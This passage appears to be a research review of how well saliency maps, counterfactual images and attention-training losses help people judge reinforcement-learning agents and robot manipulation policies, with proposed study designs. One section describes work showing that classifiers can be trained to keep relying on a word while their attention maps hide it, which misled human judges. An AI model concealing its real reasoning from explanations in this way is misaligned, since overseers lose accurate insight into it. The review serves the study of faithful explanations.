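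Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. On four decisions, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation were right. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, all four groups did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

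In other prediction studies, too, saliency maps gave people little or no help. Iyer and colleagues found that maps of whole objects helped people predict a Pacman agent's moves no more than plain screenshots did. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people learn some of the features that an image classifier responds to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

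This is to be expected, because a saliency map ranks the regions of a single frame, while predicting the agent's action requires knowing how the action changes as those regions change. If the map highlights a ghost, the agent could be fleeing ghosts or hunting them.

Counterfactual images should help people more than saliency maps do because they pair a change in the image with the agent's new action. In *RACCER* (2023), people who saw images from GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, predicted an agent's behaviour with 70.94% accuracy, and people who saw RACCER's own counterfactuals did better. Every participant saw one or the other, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method helps people more than watching the agent play.

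### Understanding a strategy and choosing an agent

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its choices, and scored the descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across the four groups, reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of saliency maps was uncertain (p = 0.086).

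The participants' descriptions also favour the bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent expected penalties for hurting its allies even when it attacked enemies had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps. Half of all participants had seen the maps, so ten is not far above the seven or eight expected by chance. The researchers had introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This may not have helped, because the maps measured how much the output depends on an object.

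In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to short videos of Pacman agents. They trained three agents with different rewards and showed each of 133 participants five clips per agent. Some participants saw ordinary moments of play, while others saw moments selected as important because the agent's predicted rewards differed widely between moves. Half of each group saw the clips with maps laid over them. Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's decisions, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents should play for them.

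Showing important moments helped people analyse the agents, but adding maps made no significant difference to any measure. Weak evidence suggested that maps improved participants' written descriptions when the clips showed important moments, and their choice of agent when the clips didn't. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, perhaps because a heat map is hard to follow in a moving video. For the cup robot, this suggests choosing carefully which runs an engineer watches. Footage of the gripper after someone had moved the lamp could be more useful than a heat map over another ordinary run.

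Counterfactual images did better on a similar task. Huber and colleagues showed people five important frames from each of three Pacman agents and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants earned a point if they named only the object that the agent's reward was built around, or that object and Pacman.

| What participants saw | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
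| Frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Frames and Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals | 28 | 1.18 |
| Frames and GANterfactual-RL counterfactuals | 23 | 1.65 |

The group sizes differ because the researchers recruited 30 people for each and then excluded nine, all from the two groups with counterfactuals. One ground for exclusion was not looking at the counterfactuals, which couldn't apply to the first group because it had none. This may have made the other two groups more careful on average, but it can't explain the whole gain, because even if all seven people excluded from the last group had scored zero, its average would still have been about 1.27.

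A more basic limitation is that the correct answer is based on the agent's reward, not on a test of the agent. An agent rewarded for eating power pills may steer by something else on the screen, as the Pong agents steered by the opponent's paddle. The score therefore measures whether people worked out what the agent was trained to do, which is useful but doesn't show whether they understood what its moves depend on.

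Huber and colleagues compare their result with two earlier Pacman studies, in which participants earned 37% of the available points with saliency maps and 60% with reward decomposition, the technique behind the reward bars. I wouldn't use these figures to rank the methods, because *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to order the types of reward by their priority for the agent, which is close to what the bars display.

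Better understanding didn't lead to better choices. When Huber and colleagues asked people which of two agents would earn more points or survive longer, neither type of counterfactual helped. The agent trained to survive lasted 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as the others, but scored only 944 points, compared with 2,036 for the normally trained agent. Someone could understand that it avoids ghosts and still assume that surviving longer earns more points. Similarly, an engineer who learns that the cup robot relies on the lamp also has to know whether the lamp will be present where the robot will work.

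### Feeling informed and being right

All 60 participants in Olson and colleagues' study said that the explanations were useful. Yet of the 30 who saw recorded frames, only 14 then identified the flawed agent, five fewer than before. Participants could find an explanation useful without being confident in their answer, and seven of those 30 ended up answering that they couldn't tell. Still, asking participants only whether the pictures had helped would have made both methods look successful.

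Ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. People who saw GANterfactual-RL images understood the agents better than people who saw frames alone, but Huber and colleagues found no sign that they were more satisfied. The test for higher satisfaction gave p = 0.996, which suggests that they were less satisfied. Some complained about visual artefacts. Researchers also trust the pictures too readily. Atrey and colleagues collected claims that researchers had based on them, and most were untested.

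*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how non-experts judge real robot arms, including ones controlled by OpenVLA. It gave 112 people recruited online success rates and descriptions of likely failures instead of heat maps. Participants tended to feel better informed when they had more types of information (a modest correlation, r = 0.27), and they tended to trust robots with higher success rates more. That trust is sensible, but feeling better informed is weaker evidence that the information helped, because it doesn't show that people's predictions improved.

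### What a study with a robot arm would need

A limited search, which did not cover passengers of automated vehicles, found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which robot operators or engineers judged a policy from saliency maps or counterfactual images. Three recent robot studies use better measures than satisfaction, although none uses heat maps. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), people watch a real robot carry out requests and say "stop" when they notice an error. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) measures how well people predict a robot's behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) examines whether an explanation leads people to give a robot arm more informative corrective demonstrations.

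For the cup robot, researchers could train some policies with the lamp always beside the cup and others with both objects moved around. They would then test what each policy relies on by moving the objects over many closed-loop rollouts. They should also include policies that depend on lighting or joint positions, and enough sound policies to measure false alarms. The participating engineers shouldn't know how many policies are flawed. Researchers should choose the videos as Sheidlower and colleagues did, showing successes and failures at random according to each robot's real success rate.

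One group of engineers would see only videos, and another would see the same videos with saliency maps. A third group should see maps computed from a different policy, which would look plausible but be unfaithful. If those maps helped just as much, the benefit of the real maps could not come from their faithfulness. The most demanding comparison would be with a group that spent the same time moving the cup and lamp and running the robot, because an engineer could do that instead of studying a map.

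Each engineer would estimate the probability that the robot succeeds in a new desk arrangement, then decide whether to approve it for a particular workplace. The average squared difference between the estimates and the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure) penalises overconfidence. Someone who is 90% confident in every prediction but right only 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

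The groups would also have to be larger than in most of the game studies. If each engineer made one decision, the study would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct. Having each engineer make several decisions would reduce that number, provided the policies differed enough that one answer didn't reveal the next.

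## Does training a policy to look at the right place make its map trustworthy?

Some robotics researchers use attention maps during training to teach the policy to attend to regions chosen in advance, mainly so that the robot succeeds more often. Li and colleagues found more attention on unimportant patches in failed runs, so moving that attention might prevent some failures. The training also produces cleaner maps, which an engineer could easily take as proof that the policy now relies on the right things.

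### A loss on attention

The usual method adds a term to the training loss:

L = L_action + λ · D(α, g)

L_action is the error in the predicted actions, α is the policy's attention over the patches, g is the target attention, D measures how far α is from g, and λ sets how much that difference counts in the loss. For the cup robot, g would be large on the cup's patches and close to zero on the lamp's. AGRA, by contrast, changes the vectors inside the network and does not constrain the attention weights.

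The methods differ mainly in where g comes from. Some researchers record where people look, or use a model that predicts it. Others draw masks by hand or take boxes from an object detector. These sources are all external to the policy and indicate what should matter. Researchers can also derive g from how the policy responds when regions are hidden, in which case g describes what the policy already uses.

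### ActGaze

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, took this last approach with π0.5, in three stages:

1. They train the policy on 200 demonstrations of a task until its validation error falls below a threshold.
2. They freeze the policy and train a small extra network, the gaze head, to predict which patches matter to it.
3. They freeze the gaze head and train the policy further, adding the squared distance between its attention and the gaze head's output to the action loss.

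The second stage depends on a relevance score for each region S:

r(S) = L_action(image with S hidden) − L_action(original image).

Both losses use the same noise, so only the image differs. Masking a whole camera view shows how much each camera matters. Within each view, the method blurs two small blocks of four patches per training step and converts their scores into relative shares. The gaze head learns to predict these shares from the unblurred image and, over many steps, to map the whole scene.

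ISS, the random-mask method, counts any change in the action, whereas r(S) is positive only if hiding the region makes the prediction worse. If a reflection makes the prediction worse, hiding it reduces the loss and the reflection gets a negative score. But if the policy uses the lamp to locate the cup, hiding the lamp increases the loss, and ActGaze then trains the policy to attend to the lamp. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the initial policy can persist in this way.

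They tested the method on four tasks that need millimetre precision or better, with 50 runs per task for each policy.

| Task | Fit | π0.5 | With ActGaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw into a cup | 11.8 mm straw, 13.8 mm opening | 37 | 44 |
| Hose into a socket | 4.6 mm hose, 5.0 mm opening | 34 | 46 |
| LEGO brick onto another | Tight fit | 44 | 48 |
| 24-pin connector | Clearance within 0.4 mm | 39 | 45 |
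| Overall success | | 77.0% | 91.5% |

Chance is very unlikely to produce 29 extra successes in 200 runs, but the gains on single tasks are less certain. The original policy's success rate on the LEGO task varies from 78% to 90% across the paper's experiments, a wider range than the 8 points ActGaze gained there. With extra LEGO pieces scattered around the target, ActGaze raised successes from 13 to 15 out of 20. Under a strong lamp, both policies succeeded 11 times out of 20, as one might expect when the disturbance isn't confined to a single region that the policy can ignore.

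To check the maps, four annotators drew boxes around what they considered relevant at each step of the task. The share of attention inside the boxes rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. This measures plausibility, because the boxes record what people think the robot should look at.

The gaze head, which learned from the original policy's responses, put 40.3% of its weight inside the same boxes. The two percentages aren't on quite the same scale, but the difference suggests that the original policy already relied on the boxed regions more than its attention map showed. ActGaze's target is therefore more likely to be faithful than a target based on human gaze. But it describes the policy before the third stage, which changed the policy enough to raise its success rate by 14.5 points. The final map is trained to match what the old policy relied on, and the new policy may rely on something different.

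### Human gaze and moving objects

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) trains π0 to attend where a person would look. A separate network predicts human gaze from short video clips, and the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this prediction and the policy's attention. Average success on LIBERO rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. The share of predicted gaze that fell on the policy's ten most attended patches rose from 19% to 51%.

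This map needs particular caution because it shows attention from a single query, produced by a learned projection, that summarises the instruction. Training can therefore improve the match partly by adjusting the projection, without changing how the action tokens attend to the image.

*A3-VLA* (2026) describes a method that finds its regions in the demonstrations. Patches that stay still before the gripper makes contact and change afterwards probably show the target object, and a segmentation model then tracks that object through the recording. The loss only sets a minimum:

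penalty = max(0, 0.25 − attention on the target)².

The penalty is zero once a quarter of the attention from the instruction's words falls on the target. The method also includes a similar loss for the robot's own body and another that brings the target's vectors closer to those of the instruction. On VLABench, success rose from 47% to 64% for π0 and from 41% to 67% for π0.5. Without the attention loss for the target, the π0 version reached only 52%, so this term contributed much of the gain. The only evidence about the maps themselves is example pictures.

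### What the higher success rates show

These results are good evidence that the extra training helped. To show that it helped by directing attention to the right regions, researchers also have to train policies to look at the wrong regions and compare the results.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two published methods on networks that answer questions about images. Both methods add a loss that trains the network to be more sensitive to regions that people marked as relevant. Accuracy on a difficult test set rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with one method and 49.1% with the other. Accuracy was 48.1% and 49.1% with random regions, and 48.0% and 49.2% with deliberately irrelevant ones. They concluded that the extra loss helped by disrupting the network's tendency to guess the answer from the wording of the question.

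The networks trained on relevant regions found those regions more often than the other networks did. Their maps improved, but this did not measurably increase accuracy.

The result doesn't hold for every method. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined several losses based on relevant regions. On one dataset, accuracy when the distribution of answers changed rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with correct regions and fell to 33.3% with random ones. Poor labels may also make useful guidance look no better than random. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that a common way of matching objects to questions marked an average of 5.4 objects as relevant in one popular dataset, when only 2.6 were.

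Among the robot studies, Pani and Yang come closest to running a random control. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the original policy succeeded 85.9% of the time and the gaze-trained one 95.5%. Training with a target that spread attention evenly over the image reduced success to 57.1%, and a target from an older, single-frame gaze model gave 86.3%, so the content of the target seems to matter. But about half of the average gain came from one of the ten tasks, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Even the uniform target raised success on that task to 70.7%, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to where people look.

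Zhu and colleagues also got a nearly uniform target when they trained the gaze head without hiding regions. The policy succeeded in 15 of 40 runs on two tasks, compared with 37 of 40 for the full method. Forcing attention onto a bad target damaged the policy, so the attention weights do affect its behaviour. This result doesn't show whether the bright patches on a good-looking map are the ones that determine the action.

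### Matching the map without changing the policy

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately separated attention from reliance. They trained text classifiers with a penalty for attending to certain words,

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on those words),

and chose tasks that the classifiers could do well only by using those words. In one task, the label was the gender of the pronouns in a short biography. Without the pronouns, a recurrent network was right 63.3% of the time. With them it was right every time, and 96.8% of its attention fell on them. After training with the penalty it was still right every time, but less than a millionth of one per cent of its attention fell on the pronouns.

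The network's recurrent layers passed each pronoun's meaning to neighbouring words before the attention step, so it still got more than 99% of the labels right when the researchers set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero. A simpler network that couldn't pass information between words compensated for the pronouns' small weights by making their vectors longer.

The manipulated maps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at the predictions of networks that used gender to decide whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original maps and none when they saw the manipulated ones.

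A VLA could do the same in both ways, because its image encoder mixes information between patches, and training can lengthen the lamp's value vector to make up for a smaller attention weight.

Robot researchers aren't trying to deceive anyone, and they design their losses to raise attention on useful regions. But raising the cup's share of the attention lowers the share for everything else. If the lamp stands beside the cup in every demonstration, the policy can follow the lamp without increasing the action loss. Moving attention to the cup then reduces the attention loss, and nothing in training discourages the policy from using the lamp.

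A network can't always find such a workaround. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to the only informative sentence in a text, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while a larger transformer stayed above 90%. A VLA is far larger than that transformer, and Pani and Yang got their best results with the weakest of three settings for λ, which leaves the network the most freedom.

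A network can also generalise well when its map looks wrong. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained image classifiers to ignore everything outside a region marked by an expert. This helped the networks cope with changed conditions, but on medical images the networks with the most correct-looking maps didn't reliably generalise best. In an artificial task, one network generalised well even though its map still highlighted the misleading cue.

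### A control that could settle it

An engineer could continue training three copies of one policy, one with only ordinary training, one to attend to the chosen regions, and one to attend to random regions of the same size. The engineer would then run the same masking tests on the original policy and all three copies, and also move the cup and the lamp separately. Moving objects is especially useful for ActGaze, because blurring produced its targets.

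Suppose the original cup robot follows the lamp. These invented figures show why the attention map alone can't settle the matter.

| Policy | Attention on the lamp | Gripper shift when the lamp moves 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 30% | 6 cm |
| Afterwards, if the policy has changed | 3% | 0.6 cm |
| Afterwards, if only the map has changed | 3% | 6 cm |

The version with random targets would show whether success depends on choosing the right regions. It would also test the map directly. If that policy's map is bright on a stretch of bare wall, but hiding the wall doesn't change the policy's actions, then the loss can change the map without changing what the policy relies on.

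None of the three robot papers ran this combination. Zhu and colleagues came close but didn't present their work as a test of the map. On the LEGO task, they repeated the second and third stages for four rounds, so from the second round on they were hiding regions from a policy that had already learned to follow the gaze head. They report that the gaze head's agreement with the annotators' boxes improved only slightly after the first round. If they trained the gaze head from scratch each round, the policy's reliance on the boxed regions changed little, even though its attention to them rose sharply. Publishing the relevance scores inside and outside the boxes, before and after training, would test this directly.

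Ying and colleagues came closest to the full control, using question answering and gradient maps. They trained one network only to answer questions and to match its map to the relevant regions, and its map did move towards them. When they hid everything else, its accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 48.8% for an ordinary network, so it had become better at using those regions. But when they hid the relevant regions instead, its average confidence in its answer was also higher, at 64% compared with 55% for the ordinary network.
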